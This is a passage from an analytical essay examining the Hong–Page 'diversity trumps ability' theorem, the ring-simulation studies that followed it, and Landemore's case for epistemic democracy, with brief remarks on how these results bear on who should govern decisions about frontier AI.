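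Kuehn considered Thompson's mathematical criticisms wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thought they reflected a misunderstanding of what social scientists use mathematics for. A model can be useful because it makes an idea precise, even if a mathematician finds the proof dull. Kuehn conceded that Thompson was right to draw attention to the role of randomness, which matters most for the computer experiment that Hong and Page reported alongside the theorem.

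The charge that the theorem restates its premises also has a quick answer. Every theorem does this, because a valid proof can't establish more than its premises imply. If this were a fault, Condorcet's theorem would have it too.

Romaniega replies that the Hong–Page theorem, unlike the Condorcet jury theorem, has a conclusion that is obvious without a calculation. A group that always succeeds clearly does better than a solver who sometimes fails, whereas few people could tell without calculating how reliable a large majority of modestly competent voters would be.

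The comparison seems right, but it isn't a reason to think that the Hong–Page theorem is false. An obvious theorem can still be useful if its premises are true of something we care about. Page has described the theorem as a mathematical truth and compared its certainty to that of 1 + 1 = 2. The conclusion does follow from the premises with that certainty, but whether any actual committee or country satisfies them is an empirical question that the proof doesn't help answer.

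### Copies and ties

The premise about copies has attracted the most ridicule. Romaniega points out that, under this premise, a million Einsteins are no better than one. Real copies of Einstein could divide up the work or take over when one got tired. Thompson notes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people are unlikely to. The assumption therefore suits software better than people, although even copies of a program can split a task if given different parts of it.

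Hong and Page knew that identical experts look odd. They called the identical experts "an artifact of the finite version" of the theorem, and said that in a more general version the best solvers are similar without being identical. Romaniega found that the general version assumes that the best solvers are clustered closely around the single best one. Page has said in lectures and articles that top performers tend to think alike, and in some fields this may well be true, for example because the same few universities train them. But the theorem assumes this similarity, so anyone who applies it to a particular group of experts has to show that those experts get stuck in the same places.

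Without copies, the result can reverse. Suppose we have only one of each of the three solvers in Romaniega's example and must choose two. Solver 1 is the best, and solvers 2 and 3 tie for second place. If we choose solver 1 and flip a coin for the other position, our pair will average 0.875. If we choose both members at random, it will average about 0.854. The random pair does slightly worse because it sometimes leaves out the best solver. In other examples the random pair does better, and we can't predict from the theorem which pair will do better in a given case.

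Ties for first place are also a problem for the theorem. Hong and Page say there must be a unique best solver if all solutions have different values and all starting points are equally likely, but Romaniega shows that this is false. For example, four solutions a, b, c and d could have values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver stays at a or b if it starts there, but moves from c to d. Another moves from a or b to c, and stays at c. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach d. If these two are the best solvers available, a group of the best can include both, and no random group can beat it.

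Lowering c to 0.49 reduces the second solver's average to 0.6175 and makes the first solver the unique best. In a large enough pool, the selected group then consists entirely of copies of the first solver, and its average is fixed at 0.625. Neither solver's way of thinking has changed, but a difference in ability that no real test could detect has taken the "best" group from perfect to mediocre.

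Romaniega also objects that the theorem lets us choose the group sizes after seeing who has been drawn, so we can keep adding members to the random group until it wins. But we could fix the sizes in advance and get nearly the same result. With ten random members and a pool of a hundred, as in the earlier example, the random group wins at least 96% of the time.

A more telling consequence of the premises is that a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best possible solution. Real groups argue and compromise, and they sometimes settle on something bad. At least one premise must be false of any group that fails to agree on the best answer, and that includes nearly every group we know.

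### A rival theorem

Romaniega proves a theorem in the same style with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity, to show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. The theorem does not use copies and allows for disagreement. Members speak in random order. If one member undoes the move that another has just made, the discussion ends and the group keeps the solution it had before the exchange.

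The ability group consists of solvers who never make a solution worse. From some solutions, they all move directly to the optimum, x*, and from every other non-optimal solution, exactly one of them can make an improvement. The diversity group has a much wider range of ideas. At almost every solution, it has members who would propose each of the better ones. But at one solution, a member moves the group to a worse one.

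The ability group always reaches x*, because the one person who can make progress eventually gets a turn. The diversity group sometimes fails to reach it, because a member may move the group up to the troublesome solution and the mistaken member may move it back down, after which the discussion ends. The diversity group's average is therefore below 1, while the ability group's is exactly 1.

These assumptions are clearly more realistic in some ways, since people do disagree, make mistakes, and don't come in unlimited copies. But only the diversity group contains anyone who makes a mistake, so the theorem doesn't cover how well able people do when one of them is wrong. The ability group also still needs diversity, because it would get stuck if no member could improve a solution that the others couldn't.

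The rule for ending discussions is the weakest part, since it is strange to let one member end the discussion by undoing another's move. If we change only this rule and let the discussion continue, the diversity group also always reaches x*. After the mistaken reversal, the group is still at a solution from which some member would propose x* directly. Because members speak in random order, that member will eventually speak before the mistaken one can interfere. The two groups then tie, and the theorem's conclusion no longer holds.

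Romaniega claims only that a plausible-sounding change of assumptions can reverse the original result, not that we can learn anything about society from the rival theorem. The rival theorem does show this, and it also shows that a group can lose a lot from a member who makes things worse, which Hong and Page exclude by assumption. But it gives no more reason to favour ability in general than their theorem gives to favour diversity.

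### What the theorem does establish

Romaniega's shorter proof contains the part of the argument that survives the objections. The best solver sometimes stops at a solution that is not optimal. By the diversity assumption, another solver can improve on it. If the best solver goes first and this other solver goes second, the pair will never do worse than the best solver alone and will sometimes do better. This argument requires no copies of solvers and no probability theory.

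If no solver is perfect, and someone can always make progress wherever the best solver gets stuck, then the best solver has a useful partner, who may be weak overall. In the four-solution example, solvers 2 and 3 have the same ability, but only solver 2 can help solver 1. Hong and Page themselves write that a person's value to a group depends on what the other members can already do. An employer who ranks applicants by individual test scores overlooks this dependence.

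Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, reaches a similar verdict. Barrett accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases and that diversity "doesn't really trump ability", but thinks critics have dismissed it too quickly. Its useful core is what Barrett calls baton-passing, in which one person takes a problem as far as they can and another carries on from there. Barrett argues that this can happen even among people who bargain because they don't share values, and that it can help explain how solutions improve over time. Lindblom's partisans, who each attend to what the others have neglected, might be an example.

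*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) points out that the theorem does not apply to a choice between two options. If there are only two solutions, somebody must be able to get from the worse one to the better one. That person also stays at the better one, and so always finds the best solution, which contradicts the assumption that nobody does. A decision to release an AI model or hold it back is such a choice, so it belongs with the jury theorems. The Hong–Page theorem is a more natural fit for the search for better safeguards, where there are many possible designs and one team can improve on another's.

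Even there, the theorem would not favour many separate decision-makers over one central body. It concerns who is in the group, and a single agency that hired people with different methods could satisfy all its assumptions. The agency might satisfy some of them more easily, since its staff could work to one standard of success and hand unfinished work to each other. Rival companies that keep their methods secret have plenty of diversity, but they may never build on each other's unfinished work.

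## The Hong–Page simulation and what later models found

Hong and Page also reported a computer simulation. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) treat it as the main support for the slogan that diversity trumps ability, and the theorem as a partial explanation. The simulation avoids the theorem's oddest premise because its ten best solvers are all different, rather than copies of one.

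### Ten solvers on a ring

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each standing for a possible solution with a random value of up to 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes. It tries its steps in turn, always in the same direction around the ring, and moves whenever a step would take it to a higher value. If the step sizes run from 1 to 20, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers.

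*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) follows a solver with steps 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1987. Point 1990 has a lower value, so the solver stays where it is. Point 1995, eight steps on, is higher, so it moves there. It then tries steps of 2, 3 and 8, the last of which wraps around the ring to point 3. All three points are lower, so the solver stops at 1995, which has a value of 82.

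The program ranks every possible solver by ability, which is again the solver's average stopping value. It puts the ten best in one group and ten drawn at random in another. As before, the members of each group take turns until all of them are stuck, which later papers call a relay.

The group of random solvers usually outscores the group of the best individual solvers. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, give Hong and Page's scores for steps of up to 12 as 92.56 for the ten best solvers and 94.53 for ten random ones. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 different rings. The best solvers averaged 92.53 and the random ones 94.82, and the random group scored higher on 97.6% of the rings. The effect is therefore reliable but small, about two points out of 100.

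The best solvers do worse as a group because they are so alike. On one ring that Grim and colleagues examined, the nine best solvers all had both 4 and 12 among their steps. Those two steps presumably happened to suit that ring, and 60 of the 1,320 possible solvers have both, so near-duplicates filled the top of the ranking. The nine best had only five different step sizes in total, while nine random solvers have about eleven of the twelve on average.

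Suppose a group has reached a point with a value of 90, so any other point has roughly a one in ten chance of being higher. A group with five different steps has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being stuck there, and a group with eleven has about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹). Reijula and Kuorikoski found that ten random solvers have all twelve steps among them in nearly half of all draws. Such a group can try every point within reach, and a group with fewer steps may not do better even if its steps are very well chosen.

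### Randomness or diversity?

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but rejected Hong and Page's explanation of it. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the places where two solvers' lists have different numbers. Thompson remarked that one could just as well call this count "hostility" and advise employers to hire people who dislike each other. In one of Thompson's runs, with steps of up to 20, the ten best solvers differed in 120 of a possible 135 places across all 45 pairs, and ten random solvers differed in 131.

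Thompson also had a more serious objection. If diversity in this sense caused the random group's success, groups with the highest possible diversity score should do better still. Thompson built several such groups, and all did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation illustrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had long used to improve algorithms.

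Daniel Singer, a philosopher and one of Grim's co-authors, replied in 2019 that the problem was the measure. The place-by-place score treats the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three steps. Ten solvers with the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on round to (10, 1, 2) reach the maximum score with only ten step sizes among them, and they never try a step longer than 10. Ten random solvers have about sixteen of the twenty step sizes on average.

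A better measure is coverage, the share of step sizes that a group has among its members. In Thompson's lists, the ten best solvers have ten of the twenty step sizes and the ten random solvers have nineteen. That gap is much wider than the one between the scores of 120 and 131. Grim and colleagues built groups by a fixed rule that maximised coverage, and these did significantly better than random groups. Thompson's explanation therefore seems wrong, since a group can beat the random ones without being random.

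Coverage makes the result easier to understand but also less surprising. Every solver in the simulation has three steps, so the best solver never knows more methods than the others. Real experts often know more, and one solver with all twenty steps would have full coverage. Thompson notes that the best possible solver would check all 2,000 points.

### When skill carries over

The "best" solvers are the best only on a particular ring. In Grim and colleagues' examples, every top solver on the first ring used steps of 4 and 12, but no top solver on the second or third ring used either. Across a hundred random rings, each step size appeared among the best solvers about as often as any other. Holman and colleagues split the ring in half and found that a solver's score on one half explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on the other.

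They conclude that the best solvers are lucky and should not count as experts. They compare these solvers to the judges at a California wine competition, whom Robert Hodgson tested by serving the same wine more than once. Only about one judge in ten rated it consistently, and those who did one year were no more likely than the others to do so the next.

Skill can carry over from one problem to another only if the problems have a pattern solvers can exploit. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscape smoother. They gave random values only to points at irregular intervals and joined these points with straight lines, which gave the ring slopes, peaks and valleys. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between these points, and a factor of zero gives the original ring.

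On these smoother rings, nearly all the best solvers have a step of 1, which lets them climb whatever slope they are on. As the valleys get wider, nearly all also have a step of 12, the longest available, which gives them the best chance of jumping across. The same method works on the next ring too.

The table combines Holman and colleagues' two findings for relay groups of nine with steps of up to 12. The middle column gives the correlation between solvers' scores on the two halves of a ring, where 1 would mean skill carried over perfectly.

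| Smoothing factor | Correlation between halves | Which group does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | Random |
| 1 | 0.78 | Random |
| 2 | 0.93 | Random |
| 3 | 0.95 | Random |
| 4 | 0.96 | Roughly equal |
| 6 | 0.96 | Best |
| 10 | 0.94 | Best |
| 20 | 0.93 | Best |

The group of best solvers scores slightly higher than the random group on the smoother rings. At a smoothing factor of 6, Grim and colleagues report average scores of 0.760 for the best group and 0.756 for the random one, out of a maximum of 1.

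Grim and colleagues take their results to suggest that diversity beats ability only where it is unclear that the best performers are really experts. The table doesn't fully support this, because at smoothing factors of 2 and 3 skill carries over almost perfectly and the random groups still win. Genuine experts can evidently lose to a mixed group if they all use similar methods.

The range of step lengths also affects which group wins. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers win when the longest step is 12, but the random group wins when it is 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, random groups do better when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. They suggest reading the range of steps as the stock of ideas available for a problem. On that reading, the advantage would shift from the best performers to a varied group as the number of known methods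 in a field grows. Larger group sizes also improve the random solvers' relative performance, while in groups of three the best solvers win in most settings.

We could apply the same kind of retest to people who look for flaws in AI models. If those who find the most flaws in one model do no better than others on the next, a team of top scorers consists mostly of people who got lucky. If they keep doing well, we would still need to check whether they are all looking for the same kinds of flaw.

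### Relays, tournaments and mixed groups

Hong and Page also tried a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once. The group then moves to the highest point anyone found, and everyone searches again from there. They reported that using a tournament instead of a relay made no difference.

Grim and colleagues found that on smoother rings, with more than about ten step sizes available, tournaments strongly favour random groups, even in many settings where the best solvers would win a relay. This is probably because experts with similar steps often report the same point, so most of their searches in a round are wasted. Nine solvers with different steps propose more distinct points, and a bad point does no harm because the group ignores it.

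Holman and colleagues also tested every mixture of top performers and random members in groups of nine. On the original random ring, with members working in a relay, groups with at least six random members all did about equally well. Performance then fell with each additional top performer who replaced a random member, and the group of only top performers did worst. The best group was built for coverage, with no step size repeated until every step size had appeared once.

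On smoother rings, the group built for coverage no longer did best, and in most settings any group with at least one expert beat it. The best relay groups were mostly experts, with one or two random solvers. In tournaments, mixed groups also did better than groups of only experts or only random solvers, and all-expert groups did worse than they had in relays. Adding one expert to a random group never hurt its performance in relays, at any smoothing factor, and tended to help in tournaments.

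These mixtures seem to be a more useful guide than the slogan about diversity and ability. They suggest that someone who has assembled eight similar experts should look for a ninth member who uses a different method, even if that person scores lower when working alone.

A group can also get variety from how its members behave. In a tournament, everyone moves to the best point found so far. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, simulated groups whose members each pick at random from the solutions they know of that are better than their own. Such groups can end up outperforming groups whose members always adopt the best solution they know of.

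### When solvers misunderstand each other

In all these simulations, solvers report their findings perfectly. People with different methods often find it hard to explain their results to one another, and Hong and Page acknowledged that their model left this out. In *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023) added errors to the reports and ran the simulation 8,400 times with various settings.

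In one version, the error grows with the difference between two solvers' steps. If a solver with steps (1, 2, 3) hands over to one with steps (10, 1, 7), the steps differ by 9, 1 and 4, for a total of 14. The error is half of that, or 7, so when the first solver passes on a peak at point 2, the second starts from point 9 instead.

With this kind of error, random teams working as a relay did significantly worse than expert teams at every level of smoothness that Hankins and colleagues tested. Mistakes build up in a relay because each member starts from a slightly wrong place and passes on a further error. A tournament limits the damage because an error enters only once per round. Hankins and colleagues describe the assumption as a worst case for diverse teams, since it gives those teams much larger errors than it gives teams of similar experts.

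Errors can also be useful. Members of expert teams tend to get stuck at the same points, and a misunderstanding may send the next member to a better one. But in some relays with random errors, the diverse teams gained ground on the experts, and Hankins and colleagues found no obvious mechanism for this.

Part of the answer may be how they generated the errors. In two of their versions, the reported location comes from a distribution whose mean is the true location's number on the ring. The spread grows with the mean, so a report about point 1,900 would be far less accurate than one about point 2. The numbering is arbitrary, and this difference in accuracy doesn't correspond to anything in real misunderstandings. The results for errors that grow with the difference between solvers are easier to interpret, and they give a good reason not to count on diversity where people have to take over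 each other's unfinished work.

### Do the results depend on the ring?

Reijula and Kuorikoski argue that the original simulation can't show how to trade ability against diversity, because the values on its ring are random and have no pattern for a more able solver to exploit. In an earlier study they had added a "stairway" to the ring, a series of rising values that a solver can climb only with the right combination of steps. For example, if the stairs are alternately 5 and 12 points apart, a solver needs both steps to keep climbing.

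On these rings, the best solvers generally did better than random ones when groups were small and the stairway needed only a few different steps. Random groups caught up as groups grew beyond about ten members, and did slightly better when groups were large and the stairway needed many different steps. The details differ from those of the smoothed rings, but in both cases the best performers gain when the problem has a pattern they can exploit, and lose that advantage when a large random group has nearly every step anyway.

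Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested a model that Hong and Page published in 2001, which Page uses for most of his informal explanations of why diversity helps. In this model, a solution is a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether a car should have each of twenty features. Each solver can try reversing a few particular sets of choices, and keeps a change if it improves the solution.

When groups started from random solutions and used their methods in varying order, Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between groups of the best solvers and groups of random ones. One reason is again that the values are random, so skill doesn't carry over. The other is that reversing the same choices twice restores them, which limits how far solvers can get. Twenty choices allow more than a million solutions, but a solver who knows four sets of reversals can reach at most sixteen of them.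 Combining different solvers' methods therefore expands the search much less than it does on the ring.

A result that appears in one model but not in a closely related one may be an artifact of the first model's design. Researchers usually address this by comparing many models with different assumptions, but whoever chooses the models can unintentionally favour a conclusion. In *Mathematical Models and Robustness Analysis in Epistemic Democracy*, Sakai (2020) therefore used the systematic review method, which involves searching the literature by fixed rules. Sakai started with 352 articles published between 2004 and 2018 and kept only five as primary studies.

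In both the ring and stairway models, varied groups generally do best on unpredictable problems, where one solution's value doesn't help predict its neighbours' values, and able groups catch up or take the lead as problems become more predictable. But the papers are not all independent evidence for this pattern. All five people who wrote the paper by Holman and colleagues also worked on the one by Grim and colleagues. One of them, Singer, wrote the program that Hankins and colleagues extended. A mistake in that program, or a questionable assumption about how to smooth a ring, could affect several of the papers. Thompson reproduced the original result separately, so that result is more secure. The best independent support for the claim that predictable problems favour experts is the stairway model, which has a different kind of pattern and still gives skilled solvers an advantage in small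 groups.

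## Landemore's argument for democratic reason

The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's work to argue for democracy. In her book *Democratic Reason*, she claims that for most political problems, an inclusive democratic procedure is likely to make better decisions than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. Democratic reason is her name for the collective intelligence of the people in politics. Hong and Page leave open whether any real group meets their conditions. Landemore thinks large groups of ordinary people come close, because people think in different ways and larger groups include more of these ways.

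### The argument in five steps

In her 2012 essay, Landemore gives a short version of the argument, which we can set out like this:

1. Political problems are hard and unpredictable, so we can't tell in advance who will be best at solving them.
2. When people deliberate about such a problem, the variety of their thinking matters more than how able each of them is.
3. The simplest way to get more variety is to include more people.
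4. Once deliberation has produced some options, a majority vote combines people's predictions about which option will work best, and variety helps here too.
5. Other things being equal, a larger and more inclusive group will therefore make better decisions than a smaller and abler one.

For the first step, Landemore borrows an observation from the Greek thinker Protagoras. When the Athenians wanted to build a warship, they listened only to shipbuilders, but anyone could speak about the city's general direction. She takes this to mean that on some questions nobody can identify the experts beforehand.

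Landemore bases the second step on the Hong–Page theorem and illustrates it with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Eleven jurors want to convict a man of murder, and the twelfth has only a vague doubt. As they talk, different jurors notice different problems with the evidence, until they all vote to acquit. She concludes that a little cognitive diversity can make up for a lot of individual incompetence. But the jurors kept talking only because they had to be unanimous. Under majority rule, they could have convicted him by eleven votes to one before the discussion began.

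### Do numbers trump ability?

Landemore calls her third step, together with the conclusion she draws from it, the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem". It isn't a mathematical theorem. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) acknowledge that she never formalised or tested it, and that Hong and Page have not proved it either.

Landemore argues mostly from everyday experience that larger groups tend to be more diverse. People are born with different aptitudes, and even those who start alike develop different habits of thought as their lives diverge. Like Page, she expects top performers to think alike, so choosing people for their ability would tend to reduce this variety. She admits that larger groups won't always be more diverse, but finds it more plausible that they are than that smaller groups are.

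A third possibility is that new members stop adding much after a certain point. In the ring simulation with twelve step sizes, each solver knows three. Three random solvers know about seven different steps between them on average, ten know about 11.3, and twenty know nearly all twelve, so a million more would add almost nothing. If there were 1,000 possible methods instead of twelve, ten solvers would know about 30, a hundred would know about 260, and a thousand would know about 950. How long new members keep helping therefore depends on how many useful methods exist.

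Landemore makes a similar point about voting in a footnote. Voters judge a candidate on a limited number of things, such as economic policy or charisma, so in a very large electorate many people will use the same ones and make the same mistakes.

Landemore and Sakai find some support for the claim in other people's models, including the simulations that mixed top performers with random solvers. But these models use groups of three to twenty members and mostly compare groups of the same size. To test whether numbers trump ability, we would need to compare a large group of ordinary solvers with a smaller group of better ones.

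A large group also can't hold a discussion. Landemore accepts this and proposes that a smaller body, chosen by lottery, deliberate on everyone's behalf, since elections would probably make it less diverse. One simulation that Landemore and Sakai reviewed gives some support to representation. Groups that split into smaller teams, each sending a representative to a final meeting, did slightly better than groups in which everyone took part directly. In practice, then, she argues more for choosing a moderately sized group at random than for including large numbers of people.

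### How the average beats the average guesser

For the voting stage, Landemore relies on a result from Page's book *The Difference*, usually called the diversity prediction theorem. It concerns people who each guess a number. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ the guess of person i, n the number of people and c the average of all their guesses. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The left side is the squared error of the group's average guess. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is the spread of their guesses around the group's average. More spread means a smaller group error, as long as the individuals' errors stay the same.

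To prove the theorem, we write each person's error, sᵢ − θ, as the sum of sᵢ − c and c − θ. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the spread, plus the group's squared error, plus a term that contains the average of sᵢ − c. That last term is zero because the guesses above the average exactly offset those below it. The theorem therefore holds for any set of guesses, even if people's errors aren't independent.

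Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 30, and the truth is 24. Their squared errors are 196, 16 and 36, which average 82.67. The group's average guess is 20, and the spread around it is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or 66.67. The theorem gives a squared error of 82.67 − 66.67 = 16 for the group, which equals (20 − 24)². The table compares this group with two others guessing the same number.

| Guesses | Average guess | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
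|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 82.67 | 66.67 | 16 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 18.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 1,562.67 | 266.67 | 1,296 |

The first group is much more diverse than the second but no more accurate, because its individual errors were larger by exactly the same amount. We can't conclude from the theorem that making a group more diverse will make it more accurate, since the new members may also be worse guessers. The theorem also doesn't imply that a group will be more accurate than its best member. In the first group, the person who guessed 20 did exactly as well as the group's average guess, and an expert who guessed 23 would have done better.

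The third group has the widest spread but is far off because everyone in it guessed too high. In reply to the worry that voters share the same prejudices, Landemore concedes that a majority vote amplifies shared mistakes, but says this can happen only if a group lacks both accuracy and diversity. The third group's members disagree a great deal by ordinary standards, yet they still share a bias. The theorem measures spread around the group's own average, which doesn't show whether a common cause pushed everyone in the same direction.

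### Three voters who are never wrong together

An election chooses between options instead of averaging votes into a number, so Landemore uses another of Page's results, about people who judge by different things. If one voter looks only at a candidate's social policy and another only at economic policy, their mistakes tend to be negatively correlated: each is more likely to be right when the other is wrong.

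Suppose a president will do well if strong on at least two of social policy, the economy and foreign affairs. Candidates are equally likely to be strong or weak on each issue, independently of the others. Three voters each look at a different issue. Each predicts correctly 75% of the time, but the majority is always right. A voter is wrong only when the other two issues both point the other way, and then the other two voters are right. If the three voters' errors were independent, the majority would be right only 84% of the time.

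This explains why Landemore thinks even a group of three can do remarkably well, whereas Condorcet's theorem guarantees near-certainty only for large groups. But the three voters are always right because between them they look at every issue that matters, and a majority vote happens to weight those issues correctly. If two of the voters looked at the same issue, the majority would be right only 75% of the time. If foreign affairs were all that mattered, the majority would also be right 75% of the time, while the voter who looked at foreign affairs would always be right.

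### When people want different things

Hong and Page assume that everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way. Even a small disagreement about the ranking can make a group do much worse. In Romaniega's four-solution example, solvers 1 and 2 together get from a to the best solution, d, with solver 2 making the move from b to c. If both must agree to every move and solver 1 considers c worse than b, the discussion ends at b, even though both think d is best and solver 1 could have reached it from c. Measured by the original values, the pair's average falls from 1.00 to 0.75, which is what solver 1 achieves alone.

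When a discussion ends early, the outcome depends more on how far each member can get without help. This favours experts, particularly if they share the same values and can keep going for longer. The group could instead vote on whether to continue from c, and a third member who preferred c would restart the discussion. But a majority can also vote to move away from the best solution, and the group may never return to it.

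Landemore's main reply is that many disagreements that appear to be about values are really about facts. Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, quotes a passage from *Democratic Reason* which suggests that Democrats and Republicans may share basic principles and disagree about the proper size of government because they disagree about how the world works. Landemore made an exception for deeply divided societies such as Lebanon. Nwanevu answers that it is at least as likely that people's values shape which facts they believe. In Knight, Landemore and colleagues' *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (2016), Landemore said that nobody yet knew how well models like hers would work when people's values differ.

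A French citizens' assembly on end-of-life care, which Landemore helped to run, offers some evidence. She described it in an interview with Agrawal (2026), *How to Fix Democracy?*. About 76% of the members wanted to liberalise the law on assisted dying, and it isn't clear that anyone fundamentally changed their mind. Yet more than 90% voted for the final report, which recommended liberalisation but devoted half its length to palliative care. A Catholic member who opposed the change thanked the majority publicly for giving her side half of the report and half of the speaking time.

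Disagreement about values didn't end the discussion early, and the members agreed on a package that both sides could accept. But their agreement didn't establish which side was right about assisted dying, so the assembly is better evidence that deliberation helps people compromise than that it helps them find correct answers.

### Yes-or-no questions

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* found that the Hong–Page theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions. The theorem therefore seems not to apply to Landemore's own example of a jury, which has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

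Landemore can reasonably reply that the jurors in the film spend most of their time looking for a convincing account of what happened, among many possible ones, and choose between the two verdicts only at the end. This fits her view that people find options by deliberating and select among them by voting. The reply doesn't help a group that can only accept or reject someone else's proposal, as in many referendums, so such a group has to rely on the voting argument alone.

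### From simulations to parliaments

Several critics, including the political scientist Paul Quirk, doubt that we can learn much about politics from the simulations. Landemore and Sakai reply, as Landemore did in 2014, that this may be a category mistake, because a model is supposed to leave out most of the world so that we can see one mechanism clearly.

This is a good defence of the models as explanations of how diversity could help. But Landemore claimed that democracies probably do make better decisions, and to support that claim she needs evidence that politics resembles the models in the ways that matter. Landemore and Sakai acknowledge that their review doesn't address this, though they mention a 2021 study of local stakeholders whose results agreed with the theory.

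Landemore also suggests looking at how democracies perform, for example whether they prevent famines and avoid wars with each other. These outcomes are worth measuring, but measuring them can't show whether cognitive diversity is the cause. A government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent a famine even if its voters are not collectively wise.

### Why include everyone?

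In *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, Ancell (2016) accepts Hong and Page's results for the sake of argument but argues, against Landemore, that they suggest at least some non-democratic alternatives would do better than democracy. The ring simulation shows how this could happen. In it, groups built to cover as many methods as possible beat random ones, so an unelected council of people chosen for their different methods might also beat a random sample of citizens.

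Landemore considers a version of this proposal, in which quotas bring in experts from different fields. She replies that quotas work better only if we know in advance what kinds of expertise politics will require. This is a good answer for a parliament, which has to deal with whatever comes up, but it is less convincing for a body that does one job repeatedly. If a panel's only task is to judge whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, we already know it needs virologists.

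### Questions without a correct answer

The political theorist Russell Muirhead argued that democracy is valuable because its procedures are legitimate, not because it gets things right. Nwanevu makes the related point that a jury tries to establish whether somebody committed a murder, but whether a country should have a death penalty or a national church depends on values that nobody can prove in the same way.

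Landemore responded to this kind of objection in the roundtable with Knight and colleagues. For factual questions, we can wait to see whether a policy works, although this may take years. For moral questions, she tentatively suggested looking at the norms on which nations have converged, such as the abolition of torture. She admitted that this gets very complicated. One difficulty is that nations can converge because they copy one another or because a powerful country insists, and such agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

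She also argued that equality alone can't justify democracy, because flipping a coin or making a randomly chosen person "queen for a day" would treat everyone equally as well. If we would still prefer a vote, we must want something more from it, and she thinks we want good decisions. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to Muirhead, similarly concludes that a legitimate democracy must owe some of its legitimacy to its potential epistemic advantages.

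Her opponents could reply that the extra ingredient is the freedom to revise any decision, however good it seems. In the same roundtable, the political theorist Nadia Urbinati called this freedom democracy's great contribution, and a coin flip doesn't provide it. But not every political question is like the one about a national church. Whether a particular AI model would enable a particular attack has a correct answer, so this objection is weak there.

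### What Landemore now grants to experts

In 2021, Landemore debated the philosopher Jason Brennan, who thinks most voters know too little to govern well. Brennan proposed that randomly chosen citizens write a test of political knowledge, and that the results determine how much each person's vote counts. According to the summary of her response, Landemore found this too elitist and unlikely to work. She also pointed out that Brennan had conceded a lot, including that democracy is still the best system available and that deliberation among random citizens is part of the solution. Mercier and Schwartzberg have since used recent findings in psychology to argue that much of the literature on citizens' incompetence relies on outdated and mistaken claims.

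By 2024, Landemore had made a concession of her own, concluding with Sakai that she and Brennan may each be partly right, but about different problems. In their view, ordinary citizens should decide unpredictable problems, experts should gain more of a say as problems become more predictable, and experts should take the lead on highly predictable or technical questions. This is a considerable retreat from the claim that democracy does better on most political problems, unless most of those problems are unpredictable.

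To find out which policy areas are unpredictable, Landemore and Sakai use an index that counts how often American newspapers mention each area alongside uncertainty. Health care scores highest, at 132, so they assign it to citizens. They assign national security and monetary policy, which score lowest at about 96, to experts, and taxes and regulation, which fall in between, to a mixture of the two. They call their assumption that the index tracks unpredictability crude, and it is hard to see why it should work. Unpredictability in the models concerns how the values of similar solutions are related, whereas newspapers might write about uncertainty for many other reasons, such as a close vote in Congress.

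Landemore's latest book, *Politics without politicians* (2026), gives experts a smaller role. In it, she calls for ordinary people chosen by lottery to govern in place of career politicians. She told Agrawal that the citizens would be "on top" and the experts "on tap". Her main example is the French climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 citizens produced 149 proposals. None was a carbon tax, although all the experts who came had recommended one. The citizens understood the case for it but thought that a tax in France alone would be self-defeating and would punish working people. According to Landemore, many of the experts eventually agreed with them.

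In that case, laypeople noticed something the experts had neglected, but this doesn't establish that the citizens were right. Nwanevu notes that Landemore herself describes the convention's proposals as comparable to what a parliament might have produced, not better. She also told Agrawal that she designed her model for peacetime, and that in a crisis an executive would need to make some decisions.

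Landemore has recently applied these ideas to AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), she discussed why officials, technical experts and AI companies should not be the only ones to decide what AI is for. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly. They argue that AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, would each prefer a shared slowdown to a race but don't trust the others to hold back. Outside evaluators could check whether companies keep their promises, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own standards. The assembly would therefore be independent of companies and governments. They value the assembly mainly because all sides might believe it, whereas in *Democratic Reason* Landemore valued inclusive groups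 for being right.

### When the members are organisations

Like the Hong–Page theorem, Landemore's argument is about who belongs to a group, and doesn't directly support having many separate decision-makers. To apply it to AI labs, agencies and states, we have to treat them as members of one loosely organised group. On many questions that group will have fewer than a dozen members.

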